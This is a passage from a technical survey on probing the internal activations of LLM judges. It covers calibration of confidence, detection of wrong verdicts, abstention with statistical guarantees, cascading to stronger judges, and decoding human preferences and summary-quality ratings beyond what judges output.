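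The researchers fitted a separate probe for each of eight open-weight judges. These were Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, a version of each fine-tuned for judging (the J1 models), and two models that use only part of their network for each token, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B. Probes on middle layers worked best. The prompt told the judges to state any doubts while reasoning, so the activations could also reflect doubts that the judge had already written down.

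The baselines for the probes were stated confidence and two methods that each run the judge ten times. The consistency method measures confidence in a verdict by the share of runs that agree with it. Majority voting picks the most common verdict and uses its share of the runs as the confidence.

### How well calibrated the probe is

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, here ten bins of width 0.1, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

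$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $n$ the total. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, so Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which has none. To compute it, one goes through the verdicts in order of confidence and keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, weighting each difference by the confidence. If the confidences are accurate, the differences cancel and the total stays near zero. The Kuiper statistic is the distance between the total's highest and lowest points. For both measures, lower is better.

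The table shows the Kuiper statistic for Llama 70B. The probe saw no training examples from the last two benchmarks.

| Method | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.152 | 0.035 |
| Consistency | 0.211 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.039 |
| Majority voting | 0.215 | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.040 |
| Probe | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.065 |

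The probe had the lowest Kuiper statistic on PPE Correctness for all eight judges. On PPE Preference, majority voting did slightly better for the two Qwen judges but used about ten times as much compute.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 4,000 labelled verdicts, while the other methods used no labels. Rescaling the judge's stated confidence to fit the same labels might have closed part of the gap, but such corrections don't always help on new items. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) rescaled the probabilities of JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. Corrections fitted on a small pilot set improved the probabilities on new items from one benchmark but worsened them on new items from two others.

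On RewardBench the ranking reversed, and the probe had the worst calibration of the four methods. The same happened with most of the other judges. For the J1 version of Llama 8B, the Kuiper statistic was 0.166 for the probe and 0.009 for stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to RewardBench being easier than JudgeBench. The eight judges were right on 86% of RewardBench pairs on average, compared with 67% on JudgeBench. A judge that always reports near-certainty looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right, while the probe looks underconfident because it gives lower probabilities.

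Their comparison of training losses supports this explanation. In a separate set of runs with Llama 70B, a probe trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, had a Kuiper statistic of 0.037 on RewardBench, compared with 0.117 for the Brier-trained probe. On JudgeBench the cross-entropy probe had the higher statistic, 0.190 compared with 0.055, so neither probe was well calibrated on both benchmarks.

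The probe's cautious confidence scores probably reflect its training data. Llama 70B was right on about 66% of PPE pairs. A detector that ignored its input and gave every verdict a confidence of 0.66 would have an ECE of about 0.02 on JudgeBench, where the judge was right 64% of the time, compared with 0.077 for the probe. The constant also has a lower ECE than the probe for all four Llama judges apart from Scout, while the probe's is slightly lower for the two Qwen judges. Good calibration on JudgeBench is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned anything about individual verdicts.

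On RewardBench, the same constant would have an ECE of 0.23 for Llama 70B, compared with the probe's 0.067. The probe raised its confidence on the easier comparisons, but not by enough. Its confidence also adjusts to the subject. Qwen 32B was right on 96% of the mathematics pairs in PPE and 67% of the coding pairs, and the probe's ECE was below 0.04 on both. However, a probe can recognise that a subject is easy without being able to tell which verdicts within it are wrong.

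### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

Suppose a judge issues 100 verdicts, 70 of them right, and a detector gives every one a confidence of 0.7. The detector's calibration error is 0, because its confidence matches the judge's accuracy. Its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives right and wrong verdicts the same confidence.

Suppose another detector gives the 70 right verdicts a confidence of 0.65 and the 30 wrong ones 0.55. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is $0.7 \times 0.35 + 0.3 \times 0.55 = 0.41$, because its confidence is too low for the right verdicts and far too high for the wrong ones. Its Brier score is about 0.18, better than the constant's, because the Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration.

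An appendix to *Calibrating LLM Judges* reports how well the probes separate right from wrong verdicts on JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues compared the probes with ten other scores, including stated confidence and several based on the probabilities of the judge's output tokens. The table shows each probe alongside the best of these alternatives.

| Judge | Probe AUROC | Best alternative | AUROC |
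|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.524 | Semantic entropy | 0.547 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.554 | Semantic entropy | 0.542 |
| Llama 70B | 0.581 | Semantic entropy | 0.581 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.632 | Stated confidence | 0.620 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.620 | Energy | 0.715 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.691 | Stated confidence | 0.689 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.712 | Stated confidence | 0.692 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, and energy is computed from the raw values behind the model's token probabilities. The probes have the highest AUROC for five of the seven judges, and the main text calls their AUROC superior, but they never lead by more than two percentage points. With only 620 pairs in the benchmark, sampling error alone can move an AUROC near 0.6 by about that much. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe trails by nearly ten points.

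For Llama 8B, the probe is barely better than guessing. The judge was right on only 55% of these pairs, so many of its right verdicts were probably lucky guesses, which may look the same as unlucky ones in the activations. For the Qwen judges, the probe is informative, but their stated confidence is nearly as informative. The study doesn't include a classifier trained on the judge's written reasoning with the same 4,000 labels, which would show whether the activations add anything to the hedges in the text.

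Some stronger judges rank their own errors much better without a probe. Li and colleagues had judges state a probability for each verdict. On JudgeBench, these probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of 0.907 for GPT-6 Astra, and JEV's label probabilities reached 0.745. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the test used 350 pairs and GPT-6 was wrong on only 7% of them. Still, they show that stated confidence is a serious alternative to any probe on a frontier judge.

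When neither the judge's activations nor its probabilities are available, a separate model can supply a weak signal. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, 2026) uses two large models to label each of 10,004 English sentences with one of six difficulty levels. Much smaller embedding models then turn each sentence into a single vector. In each embedding model's vector space, the method takes the direction between the average vectors of the two most common levels and flags sentences whose position along it doesn't fit their label. The method needs no human labels and can be applied to verdicts collected long ago.

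With ModernBERT embeddings, the method predicted the two judges' disagreements with one human rater at AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.59, compared with 0.56 and 0.57 for the probability of the judge's label. For the other rater, its AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.54, both slightly below those of the label probability. The 20 labels the method ranked as most suspicious were wrong more often than one would expect from these AUROCs. For one judge, all 20 disagreed with the human rater. Ehara expects the method to work only where difficulty shows in the wording, which is less likely in mathematics or science.

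### Withholding doubtful verdicts

In selective prediction, the system keeps verdicts whose confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$ and withholds the rest. Coverage is the share of verdicts it keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. Raising $\lambda$ lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if verdicts with higher confidence are more often correct. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

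When a detector gives all 100 verdicts a confidence of 0.7, no threshold separates correct verdicts from wrong ones, so the risk stays at 30% at any coverage. With the badly calibrated detector, a threshold of 0.6 keeps 70 verdicts, all of them correct. Choosing which verdicts to keep depends only on the order of the scores, as AUROC does, so calibration matters here only when someone sets the threshold without labelled data.

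Mukherjee and Sitaram tested selection with 50 judges on eight benchmarks of paired answers. Their probe predicts which answer people prefer, and the distance of its output from 0.5 serves as its confidence. The most confident quarter of its predictions had an accuracy of 91% to 98%. They do not say which benchmarks this range covers, but it is unlikely to include JudgeBench, where the probe's accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was only 55.5%. When they required 90% accuracy, the system could decide every pair in RewardBench 2 and 88% in an easier set, but none in the hard sets that depend on taste.

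A judge's verdict margin is how strongly its output favours one answer over the other. On LLMBar, whose pairs are built to mislead, accuracy averaged over all coverage levels was 0.822 with the probe and 0.431 with the margin. Most of this gap existed before any verdicts were selected by confidence, because the probe chose the better answer 76% of the time and the judges 46%. Selection raised the probe's accuracy by about 0.06 and lowered the judges' by about 0.03, so the judges were slightly more likely to be wrong when their margins were larger.

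On the other seven benchmarks, the two signals were about equally good at choosing which verdicts to keep. On MT-Bench, for example, selecting verdicts with either signal raised accuracy by about 0.08. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harm, the margin did slightly better overall. Using the judge's activations therefore helps mainly where its output is systematically misled.

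### A guarantee for the verdicts that remain

A threshold that worked on past data may fail on new data by bad luck. Jung and colleagues designed a procedure that limits this risk. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and a tolerated chance that the procedure fails, $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen threshold $\lambda$ then satisfies

$$P\bigl(\text{verdict agrees with the human majority} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

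The procedure needs a calibration set of verdicts with human labels. It starts at a very strict threshold, counts how many accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels, and computes an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the 90% upper bound is about 9%. The procedure lowers the threshold step by step until the bound is no longer below $\alpha$, then uses the previous threshold. To certify an error rate of 10% with 90% confidence, it must accept at least 22 verdicts, even if all of them are right.

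The researchers repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of a dataset of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$. The procedure met the target in 90.8% of the splits while keeping 55.7% of the verdicts. Trusting GPT-4's probabilities and setting the threshold to 0.9 kept 89.6% of the verdicts, but met the target in only 42% of splits. Choosing the threshold by the observed error rate, without the upper bound, met the target in 47.5% of splits.

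The guarantee assumes that the calibration set and the new verdicts are independent draws from the same distribution. It covers only the average over accepted verdicts, so errors could still cluster in one subject or language. It also covers agreement with people, which is different from being correct. Jung and colleagues tested a change in distribution by calibrating on answers from some models and testing on answers from others. Agreement still met the target in more than 90% of runs. This was a mild change, though, because the users and the kinds of question stayed the same.

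The bound holds for any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, because the threshold is chosen using labelled data. A score that ranks errors poorly leads to fewer accepted verdicts. The researchers therefore replaced GPT-4-turbo's own probability with an average over five prompts, each containing example judgments from a different annotator. On the chatbot answers, this raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. An activation probe could also supply the score, and would increase coverage to the extent that it ranks errors better than the alternatives.

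If a judge is uncertain only because it lacks a fact, it could still give a useful verdict after looking the fact up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that gives an uncertain judge web search results and has it judge again. If its uncertainty is still above a second threshold, the judge abstains. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, the 14-billion-parameter judge settled about 45% of trivia questions without a search.

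Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. But the algorithm searches many pairs and picks the one that accepts the most verdicts on the calibration data, so some pairs may pass by luck. They also report a stricter version that corrects for the size of the search. Jung and colleagues avoid the problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

### Passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge

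A system can send a case to a more expensive judge instead of withholding a verdict. Jung and colleagues chained three models this way, with a guarantee that covers the whole chain. At a target of 85% agreement on chatbot conversations, the chain kept 63.2% of verdicts, and GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of those.

Li and colleagues tested the idea with two current models, JEV, which costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 Astra, which costs about \$12. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 took over when JEV's confidence, averaged over the two orders, was below 0.9, a threshold set before the test. GPT-6 judged 31% of the 1,610 pairs. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every pair. The combination can beat the stronger judge because the two models make different mistakes.

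Most of those pairs came from RewardBench, where JEV is already about as accurate as GPT-6. On the JudgeBench pairs, the combination sent 65% to GPT-6 and was slightly less accurate than GPT-6 alone. In a live test on two new sets of hard questions, with thresholds chosen from 100 labelled pairs per set, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%. It sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and cost about a quarter less than using GPT-6 for all of them.

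Small calibration sets were a problem here too. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.7 from 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. On new JudgeBench pairs, the combination was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Using a lower confidence bound on the accuracy difference, with about 100 labels, would have cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

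None of this helps when the first judge is confidently wrong. JEV's confidence separated its right verdicts from its errors with an AUROC of 0.84 when both answers had the same style, but 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. On long answers with no reference text to check them against, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but the AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, so no threshold could make the confidence useful.

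The stronger judge may also make the same error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) collected 252 verdicts from other LLM judges on cases where JEV was confident but wrong, and 242 of them repeated JEV's answer. In some of these cases, the label may be wrong instead. A person rechecked 26 answers from a hallucination benchmark where JEV and GPT-6 had both disagreed with the label, and found that the evidence did not support the label in 24 cases. A probe trained on such labels would learn to flag correct verdicts as errors.

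## When a verdict is wrong, does the judge still hold the right answer?

A low confidence score indicates that a verdict may be wrong, but it doesn't supply a better one. Some researchers therefore train a different kind of probe, which predicts the human label (the answer people preferred or the score they gave). If a probe given only the judge's activations matches the human labels more often than the judge's verdicts do, the activations contained useful information that the verdicts did not reflect.

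The same probe can flag the judge's errors. In a pairwise comparison, the probe and the judge each pick one of two answers, so when they disagree, exactly one of them matches the human label. Suppose the judge matches people on 46% of pairs and the probe on 85%. The judge is then wrong in at least 78% of the disagreements, however their errors overlap. But if both match people on 55% of pairs, the judge is wrong in only half of the disagreements. A disagreement is therefore good evidence of a wrong verdict only when the probe is clearly more accurate than the judge.

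### Fifty judges on misleading pairs

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better on the surface is always the worse one. They ran 50 open-weight judges on each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for a position. These verdicts were less accurate than guessing. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part of the benchmark, so they were generally able to compare answers.

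For each judge, the researchers fitted two probes at the token position where the judge outputs its verdict. The "lens" probe passes each layer's vector through the judge's own output step, as if that layer were the last, and records how strongly the result favours one answer. A logistic regression then combines these numbers, one per layer, using only 41 parameters for a judge with 40 layers. The second probe, here called the full probe, uses the activations themselves, compressed to 48 components. The researchers trained each probe on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out.

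| Predictor on adversarial LLMBar | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Lens probe | 0.758 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Full probe | 0.846 |
| Lens probe, surface features removed | 0.610 |
| Full probe, surface features removed | 0.686 |
| Full probe, surface features removed, labels shuffled | 0.507 |

A rule that uses only the answers' lengths beats the lens probe and comes within five points of the full probe. A probe could therefore reach most of the 0.846 by picking up length, so that figure alone doesn't show that the activations contain a sound assessment of the answers.

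Mukherjee and Sitaram controlled for nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They used linear regression to remove from the probe's inputs whatever these features could predict, then fitted the probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to 0.686, which still left a little over half of the full probe's advantage over guessing. Removing length alone had almost the same effect as removing all nine. When they shuffled the labels and refitted the probe, accuracy was 0.507, so the fitting procedure alone does not produce the 0.686. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts 0.482.

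These controls make it hard to attribute the whole result to length, but the probe may still rely on surface features nobody measured, such as tone. This is a real concern with LLMBar because, if the more appealing answer is always the wrong one, a probe trained on the benchmark can learn to pick the less appealing answer, a rule that would work on almost no other data.

### Moving the probe to another benchmark

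A probe that has found a general signal of quality should also work on other benchmarks. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on LLMBar and applied it to RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points. If they measured this drop from the judges' own accuracy on RewardBench 2, as they did in neighbouring comparisons, the probe was right on less than 40% of pairs. A result that far below chance would suggest that the probe had learned a cue that tends to go with the better answer on LLMBar but the worse one on RewardBench 2.

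The same failure occurs on other benchmarks. When probes were tested on benchmarks absent from their training data, they beat the judges' verdicts on only one of eight. A version trained on pooled data from several datasets gained 0.03 on the dataset left out of training.

Transfer between judges worked slightly better. Probes fitted on 49 judges raised the remaining judge's accuracy by 0.08 on LLMBar, but lowered it by 0.01 on JudgeBench and 0.03 on RewardBench 2. Anyone using such a probe will therefore probably need to collect human labels for each new kind of comparison.

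Earlier work by Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) was more encouraging. They trained linear probes on activations from four model families and six datasets. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram's summary, the probes predicted preferences more accurately than the models' written judgments did and still worked when the subject changed. Probes may transfer more easily between datasets that depend less on length.

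### When probing improves on the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose the surface-confound score to predict where a probe is worth fitting. The score is the accuracy, on held-out pairs, of a classifier given only the lengths of the answers. A score near 0.5 means that length does not help predict the label. The table compares the score with the average accuracy of the 50 judges and their probes.

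| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
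| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The rank correlation between the score and the lens probe's gain is 0.90, where 1 means the two rank the benchmarks identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. With only eight benchmarks this could be fragile, but it stays between 0.86 and 0.96 whichever one is dropped. The researchers measured the gain against verdicts from a single order, and it averages 0.12. Averaging the verdicts from both orders would have achieved about 0.05 of that without a probe. The benchmarks rank the same whether the gain is measured against single-order or averaged verdicts.

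The correlation has two possible explanations. Mukherjee and Sitaram's explanation is that length biases the judge's output, while earlier layers still contain better information. The other is that a high score means length predicts the label, so a probe trained on the labels can gain by reading length from the activations. Both explanations predict larger gains on the same benchmarks.

The evidence differs between the two most extreme cases. On the length-balanced pairs from LLMBar, the probe still beat the verdicts by 20 points, which supports the first explanation. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predicted the label with 98% accuracy. With those features removed, the probe scored only 0.086 above its shuffled control, which would put it at about 0.59 if the control was near chance. The judges' verdicts scored 0.684, though length may have helped them too. Most of the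 probe's advantage on RewardBench 2 could therefore come from length.

The score is still useful in practice. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest fitting a probe when it is above about 0.75, and otherwise averaging the verdicts over both orders. They chose that threshold from these eight benchmarks and advise rechecking it in new settings.

The labels could also be used to train the judge. With 256 human labels, the lens probe raised average accuracy from 0.550 to 0.634 across four judges and three benchmarks. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, raised it to 0.724. In another comparison, full fine-tuning lowered a 24-billion-parameter judge's score from 0.700 to 0.659, while the probe scored 0.753. The researchers used default settings for that fine-tuning and do not claim that probes beat well-tuned judges. A probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute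 and leaves the judge unchanged.

### From decoding to causes

Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened in 41 of the judges to find out what affects the verdict. They ran each judge on a pair of answers, replacing the activations at one layer with those from a run with the two answers swapped. The earliest layer at which this changed the verdict was typically 58% of the way through the network. When they applied the judge's output step to intermediate layers, it first produced the verdict at 91%. These estimates are rough because they come from ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge, but the two points came in this order in 34 of 39 judges. The middle layers can thus determine the verdict before the output step can decode it.

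A small number of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, cause part of the position bias. Disabling the most important heads reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, so this finding transferred much better than the probes did.

The researchers estimated a direction for length bias in the activations and removed it. Their measure of the bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but agreement with the human labels did not change. Removing a bias therefore does not automatically lead a judge to the better answer.

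Neither the probes nor the interventions show that the judge used the information the probes decode. A probe can combine signals that no later layer combines in the same way, and it learns to do this from human labels that the judge never saw. The two kinds of evidence also seem to concern different properties, because how early an intervention could change a judge's verdict was almost unrelated to how much a probe improved on that verdict (rank correlation 0.06). Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore avoid saying that the judge "knows" the right answer.

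In their last experiment, they tested whether the decoded preferences make better training data, which does not depend on what the judge used to reach its verdicts. They labelled the same pairs of answers using a judge, a probe and humans, then trained a small model on each set of labels. They trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, and tested the models on held-out pairs with human labels.

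On LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.463 when trained on the judge's verdicts, 0.787 on the probe's choices and 0.825 on human labels. The probe's choices closed about 90% of the gap between verdicts and human labels. But the test had only 80 pairs, and always preferring the shorter answer scores about 0.80, so the model may have learned little more than to prefer shorter answers. On RewardBench 2, the probe's choices improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03 in three results, one of which the researchers count as a tie.

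### One assessment, several output formats

Changing the output format can change a judge's verdict, as in the earlier example of the boy jumping into a lake. Feldhus and colleagues investigated where in the network this happens. They used pairs of prompts that call for different ratings, such as one with two similar sentences and one with two dissimilar sentences. They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference in rating, and they call the set of most important connections a circuit.

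They traced one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for labels such as "Yes" and "No" on the same items. The part the two circuits share, mostly in the middle and later layers, is the "latent evaluator". The parts that differ are "formatters", which turn the evaluator's result into a particular output token. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

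If the latent evaluator encodes the judgment, its activations should mean the same thing under either format. To test this, the researchers recorded them on a prompt that earns five stars, then inserted them into a classification prompt that the model normally answers "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive label at least 99% of the time on four tasks and 66% on Yelp reviews. The model never answered "5", so the formatter had translated the inserted signal into the new format's vocabulary.

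The other four models gave much weaker results. Only seven of the 24 reported combinations of model and task had a success rate above 50%, and five of those were for Qwen2.5-7B. On RewardBench, the task closest to ordinary judging, the other models changed their answers 5–41% of the time. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the formatters. With three possible labels, for example, the signal is spread across them and none is strong enough to prevail. They acknowledge that the latent evaluator's activations might instead depend on the format in those cases, which would undermine the idea of a single shared judgment.

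Even a stable latent evaluator may be wrong, so reading it directly would remove the errors that the formatters introduce but keep any in the assessment itself. The researchers did find a direction in it that works as a rating without training on human labels. On most tasks, this direction came within a few points of a trained probe's rank correlation. On small sets of preference data, it beat the judge's own most probable rating in four of five models. On Yelp's five-star scale, it did worse than a simpler method that averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one.

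### Better scores for single answers

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) also tests that weighted average, along with a linear probe and the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good. It compares these three methods with ordinary scores from 1 to 5, which produce many ties. Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in 50% of pairs, and at least an equal score in 93%.

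The probes were good at choosing between two answers scored separately. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose from 0.74 with ordinary 10-point scores to 0.78 with probes for Qwen3 14B and about 0.80 for Phi-4. Some of this gain comes from avoiding ties between the 10-point scores, which the researchers broke at random. On JudgeBench, these two models' probes reached 0.88–0.90, while Mukherjee and Sitaram's full probes averaged 0.548. Nothing obvious in the two designs explains so large a gap, so the higher figure needs replication.

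The probes were worse than ordinary scores at predicting the ratings themselves. Their correlation with the reference ratings was 0.48 for Qwen3 14B, compared with 0.53 for the 10-point scores, and about 0.47 for Phi-4, compared with 0.59. Girrbach and colleagues suspect this is because the probes were trained to separate good answers from bad ones, which pushes their outputs away from intermediate scores and towards the extremes.

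Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, take the scores from all layers instead. Their method, LAGER, passes each layer's vector through the judge's output step. The result, $z_l[s]$, shows how strongly layer $l$ favours the score $s$. LAGER adds these values across layers with weights $w_l$, converts the totals to probabilities and takes the average score:

$$P(s) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_l w_l z_l[s]\right)}{\sum_{s'} \exp\left(\sum_l w_l z_l[s']\right)}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_s s\,P(s).$$

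The weights can be equal, which requires no labels, or tuned once for each judge on a small set of human scores. The researchers tested six open-weight judges on three benchmarks with human ratings from 1 to 5. The probability-weighted score from the last layer alone had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with the human ratings. LAGER raised this to 0.48 with equal weights and 0.50 with tuned ones. For one judge, InternLM3, equal weights lowered the correlation from 0.468 to 0.436.

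Tuned LAGER improved the rank correlation by about 0.07 on average when judges gave a score immediately, compared with 0.03 when they first wrote out their reasoning. Lai and colleagues found that agreement with people was highest in roughly layers 20 to 30 of two 32-layer judges and dropped at the top. They suggest that the last layer loses fine distinctions because its function is to predict the next token.

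### What two judges encode about summaries

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied single-answer scoring with probes trained on expert ratings. Two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, gave 1,600 news summaries from the SummEval benchmark separate scores from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The reference was the median rating of three experts.

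The researchers recorded the activation just before each score, at a layer near the output, and passed it through a published sparse autoencoder. They kept features that were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts rated highly, or on summaries they rated poorly. This left 42 to 87 features per judge and criterion, compared with about 2 to 6 when they shuffled the ratings. They trained a probe on these features with 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320.

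The table shows agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3 score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 score | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
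| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe did better in seven of the eight cases, all except Gemma 3 on consistency. Its two gains on relevance are small enough that they could be sampling error.

The sparse autoencoder contributed little to these results. Probes on the raw activations did nearly as well, with an alpha of 0.679 on coherence for both judges. The autoencoder's features were also not easy to interpret. Of Gemma 3's 140 distinct features, automatic descriptions linked 36 to numbers, 21 to code, and very few to anything related to summary quality.

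The figures are most striking for fluency, where much of the problem was how the judges used the scale. The median expert rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and both judges usually gave lower scores. Their unrounded scores still ranked the summaries in modest agreement with the experts. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained a simple model to predict the expert rating from the judge's probabilities for the five scores, without using activations. Alpha rose to 0.380 for Gemma 3 and 0.392 for Qwen 3.5, closing about 80% and 70% of the gap to the probes, respectively. The activations account for the rest of the gap, roughly 0.2 in alpha.

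This correction does not explain the results on the other criteria. In seven of the eight cases, the activation probe still beat the best predictor based on the judge's output.

The split between training and test data is a weakness because the same articles and systems appear in both. The summaries come from 16 systems that all summarised the same 100 articles. For a typical test summary, the training data includes about a dozen summaries of the same article and about 80 from the same system. Which article was summarised explains almost none of the variation in expert ratings, so the overlap in articles probably matters little, but which system wrote the summary explains up to 31%. A probe could recognise a system's style and predict its usual rating, which the judge's own score cannot do.

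Haldar and colleagues give two arguments against the possibility that a probe just recognises which system wrote a text. First, a probe that used 13 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached an alpha of only 0.138 on coherence and no higher than zero on the other criteria. Second, the features chosen for a criterion always predicted it better than the features for all four criteria together, whereas a probe that recognised systems should do about equally well on every criterion. Neither argument is conclusive. Activations may represent style in more detail than 13 statistics do. A system can also write fluently but choose irrelevant content, so different features could identify its strengths on different criteria. Testing on systems that were not in the training data would be more convincing.

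### The conflict over single-answer scoring

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage in using activations over the judges' own scores when judges scored one answer at a time. They used two benchmarks in Indian languages, each with 80 human scores based on a rubric. On the first, the average correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores, −0.005 for the best layer and 0.017 for a probe. On the second, the correlations were 0.013, 0.003 and −0.053.

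They had predicted this. When the prompt contains only one answer, the judge can't be biased by the order of answers or by differences in their length, so its output should have less bias to correct. But surface cues can still affect a single score, as Xu and colleagues showed experimentally. The SummEval results also conflict with the prediction, since probes improved on the judges' scores even though surface statistics were almost useless for predicting the expert ratings.

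Mukherjee and Sitaram list four differences that might explain why their results differ from LAGER's: whether the judge scores pairs or single answers, whether the material is adversarial, whether the method uses a trained probe or an untrained combination of layers, and what each method reads out. The first two can't explain this conflict, because their rubric test also used single answers and was not adversarial. The third explains little, because they tried both a probe and an untrained layer and neither helped, while LAGER improved the scores with and without tuning.

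Their broader explanation is that activations help whenever the error enters at the output stage, whether through a surface cue or poor use of the scale. Fluency on SummEval fits this explanation, because refitting the output removed most of the error. But it doesn't fully account for LAGER's gains, because LAGER improved rank correlation, which ignores any stretching or shifting of the scale that preserves the order of the answers. Avoiding tied scores doesn't explain the improvement either, because LAGER's baseline was already a weighted average. The layers before the last must carry some information about the order of the answers that the last layer's scores lack.

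A simpler explanation for the missing gain is that the judges' activations in the rubric test contained almost no signal for a probe to detect. The judges' own scores were unrelated to the human scores, whereas most judges in the LAGER experiments had correlations with human scores between about 0.3 and 0.6. A probe will not improve on a judge if the judge's output is already as accurate as its activations allow, or if the activations contain no usable signal. Near-zero correlations everywhere look more like the second case, so the result is weak evidence about judges that score reasonably well. The probe also had only 80 examples for training and testing, compared with 1,600 on SummEval, so it could have missed a weak signal.

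The near-zero figures are puzzling. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested 42 judges on two Indian-language benchmarks and found that on subjective rubrics the judges reached 58–66% of the agreement that humans reach with each other. If these are the same benchmarks, the discrepancy would have to come from differences in the sample or the measure of agreement.

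The positive results are therefore stronger evidence about single-answer scoring than the negative one, though they vary in quality. The largest gains were on SummEval, but the probes there were trained on other summaries from the same systems. LAGER with equal weights didn't have this advantage, since it used no human labels. It improved the rank correlation for five of six judges, by 0.03 on average across all six. The ratings from Girrbach and colleagues' probes show that a probe trained on preferences may not achieve even this gain when it predicts scores.

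## How are hallucinations detected from activations?

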